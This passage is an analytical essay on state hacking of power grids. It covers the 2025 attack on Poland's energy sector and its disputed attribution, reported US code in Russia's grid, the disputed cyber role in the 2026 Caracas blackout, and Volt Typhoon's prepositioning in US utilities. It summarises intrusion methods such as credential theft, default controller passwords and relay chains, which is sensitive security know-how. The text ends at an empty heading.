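Politicians disagreed about how serious the danger was. Krzysztof Gawkowski, a deputy prime minister, said Poland had come "very close to a blackout", according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Accuses Russia of Launching Major Cyberattack on Energy Grid* (2026). Donald Tusk, the prime minister, said the system had never been at risk. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* later claimed that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, although the half a million in CERT Polska's account are heating customers.

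CERT Polska examined the damaged equipment and cites the national grid operator's view, so its account is the most reliable of these. But it applies only to the sites the hackers reached that day. Dragos, an industrial security company that worked on the response, warns in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* that similar access could cause outages if attackers learned more about individual sites or reached more of them at once.

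### An attack mistaken for an accident

In August 2026 Poland disclosed that the hackers had hit a second heat plant on the same day and had managed to stop it. The plant supplies about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how its steam turbine and water treatment system shut down around seven in the morning. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the plant's staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. The staff restored the controllers from backups so quickly that customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

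The staff reported the fault to CERT Polska for information only. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and investigated anyway. The investigation took more than three months, partly because restoring the controllers had erased their logs.

The hackers reached the heat plant by a route that CERT Polska had never seen anyone use. They started at a wind farm they had already broken into. From there they got into a router connected to a private mobile data network, which the grid operator used to communicate with energy sites. Any device on the network could contact any other, and the hackers found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. They explored the plant's systems for a week from 18 December and connected to three of its Siemens controllers on 25 December. According to the staff, the controllers went into stop mode on 29 December and were locked with a password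 that nobody at the plant knew.

Afterwards the hackers damaged the controller they had used to get in and reset the wind farm's router and firewall. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because the router ran old software that kept its logs after a reset.

This was the opposite of the mistake in Vermont, where officials took an innocent connection for an attack. News of Russian hacking made the Vermont laptop look suspicious, while the contractors gave the Polish staff an ordinary explanation. Investigators corrected both mistakes by comparing each incident with what was happening at other sites, which neither utility could have done alone.

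### Dragonfly or Sandworm

CERT Polska attributes the main attack to Dragonfly because of the servers and routers the hackers used. Most were machines they had taken over from other people, and the traffic pattern between them largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had already described for Dragonfly. CERT Polska calls the attack the group's first publicly described destructive activity. Its follow-up report does not name an attacker for the second plant, but the route through the wind farm makes a single operation likely.

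Two security companies link the attack to Sandworm, a group that the US government says is part of Russian military intelligence and that caused the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. ESET, whose software blocked DynoWiper at the heat plant, attributes the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence. DynoWiper resembled a wiper that Sandworm had used in Ukraine, and the hackers spread it across the plant's network by a method Sandworm often uses. Dragos blames, with moderate confidence, a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska saw the similarities too but considered them too general to settle who was responsible.

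Both could be partly right. ESET attributes only the wiper to Sandworm and says that another group may have done the earlier work. In 2025 it saw UAC-0099 break into organisations in Ukraine and pass the access on to Sandworm. In Poland, however, the hackers also deployed the wiper through infrastructure linked to Dragonfly. If Dragonfly did hand over to Sandworm, it probably shared its servers as well.

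On 13 July 2026 Britain and the EU's member states formally blamed Centre 16. The EU said the unit had carried out "disruptive sabotage operations" in Poland, including against heat and power plants. The governments may have had secret intelligence, but their statements contain no new technical evidence. The dispute has not quite ended, and MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, still listed both attributions at the end of July. Russia denies carrying out such attacks, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

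Which group was responsible matters because the two have different histories. Sandworm was already known for sabotage, and ESET says it had attacked Polish logistics companies in 2022 while posing as a ransomware gang. If it was responsible, it had moved on to Poland's energy sector. Dragonfly was known for quiet access, so its involvement would mean it had started to destroy things. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in *Polish officials blame Russian domestic spy agency for Dec 29 cyberattacks* (Vicens, 2026) that Dragonfly had always had the means to do this and that "the question was always did they have the motivation".

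I would give more weight to the Dragonfly attribution because it is based on both how the hackers got in and how they did the damage.

 

That makes it harder to regard Dragonfly's access elsewhere as mere espionage, because the group no longer has a record of never causing damage. It does not prove that the group was preparing for sabotage in American networks before 2018, since Russia's war in Ukraine may have changed the group's orders. Sandworm's history in Poland suggests this, because ESET says it mostly spied on Polish energy companies before the full-scale invasion and began destructive attacks there only afterwards.

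The response to the attack was diplomatic and financial. In the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026), Tusk promised stronger safeguards, including a new cybersecurity law. When the allies blamed Centre 16 in July, the EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations, and Britain sanctioned 24 targets, both over a range of Russian activities. Koroleva (2026), in *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*, points out that the EU did not sanction Centre 16 itself.

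Centre 16 is still breaking into networks. On the day of the sanctions, American and allied agencies warned in NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026) that the group was exploiting badly configured routers around the world, with energy among the sectors most at risk. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said the Russian activity aimed "either to capture information, or sabotage", according to WSLS's *EU targets Russian intelligence officers accused of running a yearslong cyber spying* (2026). A company that finds the group in its router would therefore have to allow for both spying and sabotage.

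## Reported US code in Russia's grid and the 2026 Caracas blackout

While Russian hackers explored American power companies, the United States was reportedly doing the same in Russia. On 15 June 2019 The New York Times reported, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's arm for operations in computer networks, had placed potentially crippling malware inside Russia's electric grid. Officials told the newspaper that the United States had kept reconnaissance probes in the grid's control systems since at least 2012. The newer code went deeper and was more aggressive than anything the United States had tried there before. The officials did not say how deep, so nobody outside the government could tell whether it would have blacked out a city or done very little. The Times found no evidence that the Americans had ever used it to turn off the power.

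The disclosure looks more like a signal than any other public case, including the remarks about Volt Typhoon that Chinese officials later made in Geneva. American officials described the access to reporters, and other officials let the story run. Some officials said the code was meant as a warning, while others said it would let the United States respond if Vladimir Putin became more aggressive. The two purposes are compatible, since a warning works better with a real capability behind it. A Russian engineer who found the code could not have told which purpose mattered more.

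### The new authorities

In the summer of 2018 President Trump issued a classified order, NSPM 13, that gave the head of Cyber Command, General Paul Nakasone, much more freedom to conduct offensive operations without asking the president. Congress passed a defence bill at about the same time, and the Times thought the work in the Russian grid relied on it. According to *The Law of Military Cyber Operations and the New NDAA* (Chesney, 2018), other agencies had apparently been arguing that secret military hacking outside war zones might count as covert action, which needs a formal finding by the president. Because of these objections, the Pentagon had kept to operations it could have run openly, from computers traceable to the United States. The bill was meant to end the argument by classing clandestine hacking as a traditional military activity, and the defence secretary could now approve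 such operations.

The wording of the law is little help in interpreting the implanted code. The US Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* (2019) lists both "preparation of the environment" and "deterrence of hostilities" as purposes for which the military may operate. It defines a clandestine operation as one meant not to be apparent or publicly acknowledged. Another section of the same 2018 act makes it US policy to let adversaries know, when appropriate, that the country has the cyber capabilities to punish them. A government can follow both rules by hiding the code while advertising that it exists, which is roughly what happened in June 2019.

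### The disclosure and the reactions to it

Four days before the Times article appeared, John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the administration was "opening the aperture" for cyber operations and would penalize its adversaries "until you get the point". He was talking about election interference and commercial espionage, with China in mind as well as Russia, though the Times presented his remarks as part of the policy its article described. CyberScoop's *U.S. ramping up offensive cyber measures to stop economic attacks, Bolton says* covered the speech mainly as a warning about stolen trade secrets. Bolton declined to answer the Times's questions about the Russian grid. Without the article, officials in Moscow would have had little reason to connect the speech with power stations.

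National Security Council officials also declined to comment on the operation, but they told the Times they had no national security concerns about the details it planned to publish. The newspaper suggested that the Americans might have wanted the Russians to notice some of the intrusions, and GZERO Media (2019) said the leak was probably intentional. That is a reasonable guess, though officials might have seen little harm in an article that revealed no techniques.

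Moscow had already heard much of this. Shortly before the 2016 US election, Dilanian, Arkin and McFadden (2016) reported for NBC News that American military hackers were inside Russia's grid, its telecommunications networks and the Kremlin's command systems. Moscow asked Washington to explain, according to SecurityWeek's *Russia Demands Explanation for US Military Hacking Reports*. The next year, The Washington Post reported that President Obama had approved implants in Russian infrastructure that the Americans could trigger remotely. CyberScoop, summarising the story, said the project was still unfinished when Obama left office.

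Trump then muddied any signal the officials had meant to send. In two tweets quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump calls newspaper report on Russia power grid hacking by US ‘treason’* (2019), he called the story a "virtual act of Treason" and said it was not true. He may not have known about the operation, as two administration officials told the Times they believed nobody had briefed him in any detail. Pentagon and intelligence officials hesitated to brief him because they feared he would cancel the operation or mention it to foreign officials.

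The Kremlin's response was mild. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, pointed out that Trump had denied the story, according to TASS's *US cyberwar against Russia is hypothetical possibility, says Kremlin spokesman*. Peskov added that if American agencies were doing this without telling their president, cyberwar against Russia might be a hypothetical possibility. Russia's Energy Ministry said it had received no information about attacks on the grid, according to a second Times article in the NZ Herald. An unnamed security source quoted in Reuters' *Russia Thwarts U.S. Cyber Attacks on Its Infrastructure* (2019) said that Russia saw such attempts and neutralised them. The ministry's and the source's statements are hard to reconcile, and neither shows that anyone in Russia found the code. Ruslan Pukhov, a Russian arms expert, called the report a direct challenge that Moscow could not leave unanswered,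 but Peskov left open the possibility of a brief meeting between Putin and Trump at the G20 summit later that month. Trump's denial may have given Moscow an excuse not to react.

### What Russia was supposed to conclude

A warning is only useful if the other side can tell what to stop doing. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, asked whether the operation was part of "persistent engagement", Cyber Command's strategy of continually confronting its rivals online, or whether the United States was preparing the battlefield. The strategy mostly involved hackers targeting other hackers, as when Cyber Command disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread political disinformation, in 2018. The project thought the implants went well beyond this, because an electric grid is not attacking anyone.

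The project saw the reported implants as an attempt at deterrence and compared them to the minefield in Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, where a state deters by laying mines and then waiting. But Washington had not publicly told Russia where the minefield began. The project could think of nothing Russia could do to end the threat, short of giving up cyber operations altogether, though it acknowledged that officials might have explained themselves in private.

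In the Times article, some officials did describe a more specific aim. They said that Cyber Command had considered the possibility that Russia would cause selective blackouts in key states during the 2020 election, and that it needed a deterrent. A threat to answer a blackout with a blackout is at least easy to understand, but this one came from unnamed officials, deep in a long newspaper article that the president had called false.

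Leonid Bershidsky, in a Bloomberg column that The Moscow Times republished, thought the message was about procedure. In his view, Russian leaders already knew that the Americans were trying to get into the grid, but they learned from the article that the defence secretary could approve it under an obscure law. There was therefore no point in Putin complaining to Trump, who might not know what was happening. Peskov did pick up on this point, which slightly supports Bershidsky's reading, although a spokesman who wanted to embarrass the White House would have done the same.

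### Revealing access and keeping it

Chesney told the Times that the operation was "21st-century gunboat diplomacy". The United States used to park warships within sight of the shore, and now perhaps it gets into the electric grid. But a gunboat is just as dangerous after people on the shore have seen it. Code in a control system deters nobody until the victim hears about it, and engineers can remove it once they know where it is.

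*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes this as a general problem with secret military capabilities. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but its leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring told the Soviets anyway, and the United States took years to recover some of the ability it lost. A state can instead announce that it has a capability without showing it, but then its rival may not believe the claim. It can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works, as the United States apparently managed to do with stealth aircraft in the 1980s by feeding misleading details to Soviet intelligence.

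Green and Long think revealing a capability makes most sense when it is not unique and the rival would be slow to counter it. Russia's grid seems to fit. Bershidsky noted that the state grid company ran 507,000 substations, was in the middle of switching to digital equipment, and had bought three-quarters of its equipment from the West. Bershidsky added that if American intelligence had put implants in the equipment before delivery, Russia might never detect them. Defenders who are warned that there is malware somewhere in such a system know to search for it but don't know where to look.

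Lin (2019), in *U.S. Cyber Infiltration of the Russian Electric Grid*, reached a similar conclusion from the fact that American officials did not object to the article. Lin reasoned that if they had had only one way to disrupt the Russian grid, they would have been foolish to reveal even that it existed, so they probably had several. If that is right, a state can sometimes prove that it has the technical means to carry out a cyber threat without losing them. The usual argument against cyber deterrence assumes instead that the attacker has only one method of attack, which the victim blocks after seeing it demonstrated.

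The inference assumes that the officials who raised no objection knew how many ways into the grid the United States had, when even the president may not have known about the operation. Officials who were bluffing would not have objected either. Lin also limits the claim to technical credibility. Russia could believe that the United States was able to cut its power and still doubt that it would, because a blackout might kill civilians and Russian hackers could retaliate against the American grid. The disclosure might therefore have helped to deter something as serious as an attack on US power stations. It was much less likely to stop the election interference and theft of secrets that Bolton had complained about, since few people would expect the United States to respond to those with a blackout.

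In 2019, the message came from officials talking to a newspaper, and nobody has reported that the code itself contained one. So a government that finds American code in its grid has little reason to think the code is a warning unless American officials have said something, in public or in private. Even then, it has to assume that the United States might use the code.

### The blackout in Caracas

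On 3 January 2026 US forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Parts of the city lost power. Trump said afterwards that the lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had been "layering different effects" to open a path for the raid. Neither said hackers had cut the power.

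Later that month, unnamed officials told The New York Times that hackers had cut the power in Caracas and restored it within minutes for most residents. Some neighbourhoods near the base where the Americans seized Maduro had no power for up to 36 hours, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. Several accounts, including SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*, still give an earlier figure of three days.

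Some outlets treated the cyber explanation as settled. Fortune (2026) attributed the blackout to an invisible manipulation of control systems, not to bombed towers or severed lines. By then, photographs of wrecked substations had been public for more than two weeks.

CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes physical damage at three substations. Images from two of them, Panamericana and Escuela Militar, show apparent bullet marks, destroyed equipment and leaking oil. Videos from the third, in the Fuerte Tiuna military complex, show damage and some fires still burning. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in conflicts, confirmed the locations. The Venezuelan government blamed missiles and said that several transmission lines were out of service. Earl Shockley, a grid operations engineer for forty years, saw what looked like .50-calibre bullet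 holes in the walls. The grid and military specialists CyberScoop interviewed agreed that this damage alone could explain the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs the security company Ampyx Cyber, asked why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would also need hackers.

The technical case for hacking rests mainly on how the power went out and returned. In Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer, pointed to videos in which the lights go off at once, without the flickering of a rolling blackout. Several substations also regained power within two hours, and Barlet argued that bombed ones would have taken longer. But experts told CyberScoop that outages of a couple of hours were consistent with a physical attack. Because specialists disagree about whether a physical attack could cause such a short outage,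 its length is weak evidence for either explanation.

The blackout may have had other causes. J. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that spies or Venezuelan accomplices could have flipped the switches by hand. *Layered Ambiguity*, Louise Marie Hurel's analysis for the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses graphite bombs, which short-circuit electrical equipment.

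It is unclear how much of Caracas lost power. Officials cited by the Times said the outage affected most residents. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer with a team in the country, told CyberScoop that very few areas had lost power. Miller had also seen no proof of a widespread outage.

Both accounts may be partly right. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, suggested hackers might have attacked the power system first so that more of the missiles would get through. Shockley thought physical damage could then have stopped operators from restoring the grid quickly. This would explain why most people had power again within minutes while the area around the base waited much longer. But gunfire alone might have produced much the same pattern if it wrecked a few substations and operators rerouted power around them.

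Goodin (2026), in *Why I'm withholding certainty that "precise" US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*, noted that the officials who spoke to the Times had not explained how the hackers disrupted the power, and preferred to wait for forensic evidence. That evidence may never come, since Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told Axios that Corpoelec, Venezuela's state power company, might not have the data investigators would need. Physical attack is the only cause supported by public evidence so far. The claim of a cyber operation rests on unnamed officials and on hints from Trump and Caine, all of them on the side that would benefit from a reputation for precise hacking.

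### How other states might read US access after Caracas

Venezuela's grid had been decaying for years, which made it hard for the country to tell sabotage from an ordinary failure. In 2019 a blackout hit at least 18 states, and Maduro blamed an American cyber attack. Most experts blamed poor maintenance and a fire that destroyed transmission lines from the Guri dam, which supplies 70 to 80 per cent of Venezuela's electricity. A government that has claimed sabotage without evidence will have trouble convincing others when a later claim is true.

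The United States reportedly hacked Maduro's government during Trump's first term. *The Cyber Regime Change Pipe Dream* (Uren, 2025) summarises CNN's reporting on two operations. The CIA disabled the computer network of Maduro's intelligence service, and Cyber Command interrupted the satellite communications of Russian mercenaries who had come to protect him. Both operations worked technically, but Maduro stayed in power.

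Hurel thinks the United States almost certainly had access to Venezuelan networks before the raid, but that outsiders cannot know whether it used the access to disrupt anything. There is better evidence that it used cyber access for spying. In September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, publicly credited the agency's cyber operations with the intelligence that let special forces find Maduro and seize him within four minutes of landing. In *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*, Matishak (2026) calls this the most public acknowledgement so far of hacking's role in one of the administration's major military operations.

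This makes it less reassuring to conclude that an implant is for espionage. Shockley pointed out that someone who monitors a grid learns where the power flows and which single failure would cut off a whole area. That information can be used in an air attack as well as a cyberattack, so a government that finds American access in its grid cannot rule out preparation for an attack, even if it proves that the code can only copy data.

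Hurel expects China and Russia to study how the Americans combined hacking with other methods. They may well overestimate the hacking because of Trump's boast and what the Times's sources said. If so, they would be more likely to treat any American foothold in their own grids as a way for Washington to cut the power on the first night of a war.

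## How the United States came to read Volt Typhoon as war preparation

In February 2024, almost two years before the Caracas raid, the US government publicly concluded that Chinese hackers had broken into American infrastructure so they could disrupt it in a war. Nine months earlier, the first public report on the same hackers, a group Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had described them largely as spies. Officials changed their reading because of where the hackers went and how they behaved once inside. The government published no destructive code as evidence.

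### From moderate to high confidence

Microsoft (2023) reported on 24 May that Volt Typhoon had been active since mid-2021 and had broken into organisations on Guam, the US island in the western Pacific, and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. But Microsoft also said that the group typically spied, and that its behaviour suggested it "intends to perform espionage" and stay hidden for as long as possible. Both could be true, since a spy with access to a telephone company's network on Guam could later use that access to disrupt service.

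The United States and four allies issued an advisory on the same day. According to Lostri (2023), it described the hackers' techniques and warned that the hackers might use them against targets worldwide. MeriTalk reported that Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, introduced the advisory by recalling years of Chinese theft of intellectual property.

Over the following months, American investigators worked inside victims' networks and found a much broader campaign. Volt Typhoon had hidden its traffic by routing it through the KV Botnet, a collection of hijacked devices under common control, so that it seemed to come from ordinary American homes and offices. In December 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted the botnet's malware from hundreds of small routers. Most were Cisco and Netgear models so old that their makers no longer issued security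 updates. The FBI also blocked the routers from contacting the machines that controlled them. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, restarting a router would undo the block and leave it open to reinfection.

The department announced the operation on 31 January 2024. On the same day, four senior officials testified to the House Select Committee on the CCP (*The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security*, 2024). Harry Coker, the national cyber director, said the hackers wanted to hinder American mobilisation early in a conflict, not to get money or secrets. General Nakasone, still head of Cyber Command, said they had no reason to be in American water or power systems, and that democracies like the United States do not target civilian infrastructure. His claim about democracies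 is hard to reconcile with reports that Cyber Command had put code in Russia's power grid while he led it.

Easterly told the committee that Volt Typhoon was "not a malware issue", after several members spoke of malware waiting for someone to activate it. The hackers had found ways to act like system administrators. Investigators had mostly found stolen logins rather than the Stuxnet-like malware the politicians were imagining.

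A week later, the US agencies and their partners published their full assessment, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). They now had high confidence that Volt Typhoon was positioning itself in office networks so that it could move to operational technology and disrupt it. Microsoft had been concerned about communications with Asia, and the agencies were also concerned about power, water and transport. They expected China to use the access only in a major crisis or conflict, and did not say that it had decided to attack. China denies any involvement.

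### What Littleton saw

On a Friday afternoon in November 2023, someone claiming to be from the FBI phoned Nick Lawler, who runs the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The caller said that Chinese hackers had broken in, and asked him to click on a link sent to his personal email address. Lawler suspected a scam and rang the local FBI office, but was not convinced until federal agents turned up on Monday morning. The American Public Power Association, which tells the story, says he found a hack unlikely because the utility generates no electricity and is not part of the bulk electric system, and because Littleton has about 10,000 residents and is not a major supplier to the federal government or a military base.

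The hackers had been in the network since February, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*. They got in through a firewall that a contractor had failed to patch, then used stolen logins to pass as employees. By luck, the utility had begun installing sensors on its control network a month or two before the call. The sensors helped their supplier, Dragos, follow the intruders from machine to machine, close to the operational technology. The hackers had been after operating procedures for the control equipment and the layout of the grid, and had taken no sensitive customer data.

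Accounts differ on what kept the hackers from the controls. A MITRE notice of a *Dark Reading* article credits barriers between the utility's networks. Lawler, of the utility, says the network was flat, so anyone with an administrator's password could reach all of it, and Dragos, the utility's contractor, also found office and control traffic mixed together. Lawler and Dragos should know best. If they are right, little stopped the hackers from taking control, and they either had not got round to it or did not want to yet.

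Federal officials asked to watch the hackers for about another month before removing them. This left the utility exposed but let officials study what the hackers did. Littleton then rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help.

To the utility, the intrusion looked much like the unexplained administrator account in the earlier example. Only the government could see that the same thing was happening at about 200 other organisations. Even so, the association's account of the FBI's call describes them all as victims of "cyber espionage".

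Tim Haugh, who took over the NSA and Cyber Command in 2024, later read the case very differently. In CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing*, he said that Littleton offered China no economic advantage and no foreign intelligence worth collecting, and that the access would be useful only in a crisis or conflict.

### Whether spies would have done the same

The agencies argued that Volt Typhoon's choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. They had confirmed intrusions mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, and some of the victims were small organisations that served larger ones or important places. The argument is weak for some of these targets. Access to a telephone company on Guam could give Chinese intelligence a great deal of information about American forces, and hackers often reach bigger targets through small suppliers, as Dragonfly did. The agencies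 also drew their evidence from investigations at infrastructure organisations, so infrastructure was bound to dominate the list. Microsoft's earlier list of victims had included government, education and information technology.

The argument is stronger for places that hold few secrets. Spies might still end up in a town's water utility by accident, because exploiting a flaw in a common firewall gets them into whichever organisations haven't patched it. This could explain how the hackers got into Littleton's utility, but it doesn't explain why they stayed for ten months or wanted the layout of its grid.

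Littleton is also a puzzle if China was preparing for war, because disabling its utility would hardly slow a military deployment. Coker's explanation fits Guam much better. Easterly offered another explanation, that China expected widespread failures of pipelines, telephones and water systems to crush the American will to defend Taiwan. Haugh suggested that trouble at home would draw attention and resources away from the Pacific. Littleton makes sense as a target if China wanted to cause panic or distraction, or just to gain as many footholds as possible.

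The hackers' methods reveal much less about their purpose. Volt Typhoon specialises in *living off the land*, which means breaking in with a system's own administrative tools and stolen credentials instead of malware. According to CISA, the group first studies the organisation and its staff. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen logins outside working hours, when the activity would have looked odd. It usually enters through a flaw in a router, firewall or other internet-facing device and obtains an administrator's password. It then connects to the domain controller, the server that checks logins across a Windows network, uses Windows backup tools to copy the database of user accounts and scrambled passwords, and probably cracks the passwords on its own computers.

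A spy would have good reason to work the same way, but the method helps explain why the government had no payload to show. Analysts can take malware apart to learn what it was built to do, but they can't tell from a stolen password what the intruder planned to do with it.

In some networks the hackers had kept their access for at least five years. Spies also stay for years, but they normally use the time to collect new information, while Volt Typhoon mostly collected passwords. It probably copied the account database from three of one victim's domain controllers over four years, and it copied another victim's database twice in nine months. Passwords change, so the hackers had to keep stealing them to be sure of getting back in. Otherwise they did little except explore. The agencies concluded that the hackers wanted to keep the access for later.

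This is good evidence, but it has two weaknesses. The hackers selectively deleted logs, so investigators may have missed some theft of documents. An intelligence service might also keep hidden access to a network in case it later became worth spying on.

The hackers' movement towards operational technology is the hardest evidence to explain as espionage. At one water utility, they spent nine months moving through the network and reached a server that managed virtual machines next to the control systems. There they listed the connections saved in a remote-login program, which could have given them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The agencies thought the hackers had probably chosen this server as a route to the controls. Reaching the server is ambiguous evidence on its own, because a server like this is valuable to any intruder.

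Other steps are less ambiguous. The hackers tried manufacturers' default passwords on operational technology, which a spy who only wanted documents would have no need to do. In one confirmed case, they got into a control system and could have reached a second. They also took diagrams of control systems, relays and switchgear from another victim's file server. China might want such diagrams to copy the technology, though the manufacturers would be a better source, or to choose targets for missiles, which would still be preparation for war.

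The agencies describe only one confirmed move into a control system in a campaign with hundreds of victims, so their high confidence must rest on the overall pattern, secret intelligence, or both. The pattern is persuasive because a plan to disrupt infrastructure would account for intrusions that otherwise need different explanations. The hackers might have entered networks in Guam to spy, they might have reached Littleton by accident, and where they stayed quiet they might have been holding their access in reserve.

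Officials also had a possible war over Taiwan in mind. Mike Gallagher, the chairman, opened the hearing by wondering whether preparation for an invasion had already begun, and Christopher Wray, the FBI director, said China's leaders had 2027 circled on their calendar. Easterly cited Chinese military doctrine about causing panic in an adversary's society. The same logins in a utility's network would probably have alarmed officials less if they had seen no obvious reason for China to want to cut the power.

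### Salt Typhoon and the espionage label

Salt Typhoon, the Chinese operation inside American telephone companies, resembled Volt Typhoon in that its hackers came in through routers, firewalls and similar devices and stayed for a long time. According to DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon*, they also put implants in firmware to keep their access. Judged by technique alone, these implants look more alarming than Volt Typhoon's use of stolen logins.

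The United States read Salt Typhoon as espionage because of what the hackers took. They collected subscribers' records and data from the systems that telephone companies use for lawful wiretaps. Silent Push's *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841* reports that they gained access to metadata, such as records of who called whom, on more than a million American mobile phone users. This information is valuable in itself to a foreign intelligence service, and the wiretap systems could also show which suspected spies the United States was watching. Espionage was enough to explain why China wanted the data, without assuming that it was preparing for war.

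But an intruder who can read a telephone company's traffic may also be able to interrupt it, and Microsoft had originally feared that Volt Typhoon would disrupt communications. GovConExec's *NSA, Allied Partners Detail China-Backed Cyberattacks on Critical Networks* reports a later warning that Chinese state hackers were seeking long-term access to telecommunications, government and military networks. Espionage would explain why the Salt Typhoon hackers broke in, but China might still use their access for disruption in a war over Taiwan.

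Some still describe Volt Typhoon as espionage. On the day of the congressional hearing, Rappler carried a report that quoted Wray on preparations for "real-world harm" and then mentioned a "cyber-spying operation". In April 2026, CISA and agencies in several other countries warned about networks of hijacked devices. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026), they said that groups such as Volt Typhoon used these networks to spy and steal data.

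The clearest example comes from EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents. Its September case study, *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), calls Volt Typhoon a "long-running espionage campaign" and in the same sentence reports the assessment that it was prepositioning for a conflict over Taiwan. The database lists the incident type as data theft and hijacking. That accurately describes what the hackers have done so far, since they have stolen passwords and diagrams but have not turned anything off. A database that classifies incidents by their effects will put almost any prepositioning under espionage until an attack happens. The Council on Foreign Relations' database did the same with Dragonfly.

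### Silent Train

The KV Botnet operation did not stop Volt Typhoon. On 28 October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecommunications company Lumen, published *Silent Train* (Lumen, 2026), which describes the group's other way of hiding. Zetter's *Silent Train* (2026) points out that American officials had called the group highly sophisticated for years but had given few details to support this. Lumen's report supplied some of those details.

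Silent Train is a method for building temporary chains of hijacked devices. The hackers pass their traffic through a series of home routers, internet-connected gadgets and company equipment, so the victim sees only the last device. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that they could build a new chain from different devices in less than two minutes. Sessions lasted about four hours on average, and the hackers cleaned up extensively. They used more than 27 classes of device and reserved particular types for particular positions in the chain.

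The hackers had used the method since late 2023 and relied on it more after the FBI's operation. The FBI had been able to clean the KV Botnet because its routers were identifiable and carried the same malware. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said that Silent Train had no single network to take down. Removing one chain would achieve little if the hackers could replace it in two minutes. The FBI's success may have pushed them towards a method that was harder to disrupt.

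Zorz (2026), in *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*, says Volt Typhoon used the relay network to hide its most sensitive intrusions. Many of these targeted central management platforms, which organisations or their contractors use to administer large numbers of devices. Researchers confirmed zero-day attacks on four such products. One break-in could give access to many networks, which would be useful for both espionage and sabotage.

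Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of victims, and Horka warned that this was not a complete count. They included organisations in water, energy, rail, aviation and the emergency services, which fit the preparation reading. They also included government bodies, defence contractors and universities, which are normal targets for spies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, adds Energy Department facilities, citing unnamed sources. The 2024 argument from choice of targets now looks less clear-cut. Volt Typhoon may well both spy and prepare for war, in which case a victim cannot infer the purpose of an intrusion just from knowing that the group was responsible.

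The findings count more heavily against reading Volt Typhoon as a signal. Horka told Kapko that the hackers had devoted considerable effort "purely to making important operations difficult to discover and trace". An intruder who wanted to be noticed would have no reason to do this. By February 2024 Washington had also publicly announced that China was inside its infrastructure. If China had only wanted the Americans to notice, it had already succeeded, yet the hackers kept hiding and looking for new ways in.

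Concealment does little to distinguish war preparation from espionage, because spies use elaborate concealment too. Lumen has described a service that lets Chinese espionage operators choose ready-made relays or build their own paths to a target.

China might still use the access to make a threat. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told CBS News that China might later want to reveal what it could do, to deter the United States from fighting. China would need the access to survive until then, which is a good reason to hide it now. Chinese officials may also have decided to exploit the discovery afterwards, in their remarks in Geneva. But the hackers did not announce themselves at Littleton, and the utility learned about them only because the FBI called.

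## Whether Volt Typhoon was meant as a warning

At a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, a Chinese diplomat appeared to tell American officials that Volt Typhoon's hacking was a response to US support for Taiwan. Most of the Americans present took this as an admission and a warning. If they were right, China had used its access to American water and power systems without turning anything off. China has always publicly denied any connection with the hackers.

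### China's public denials

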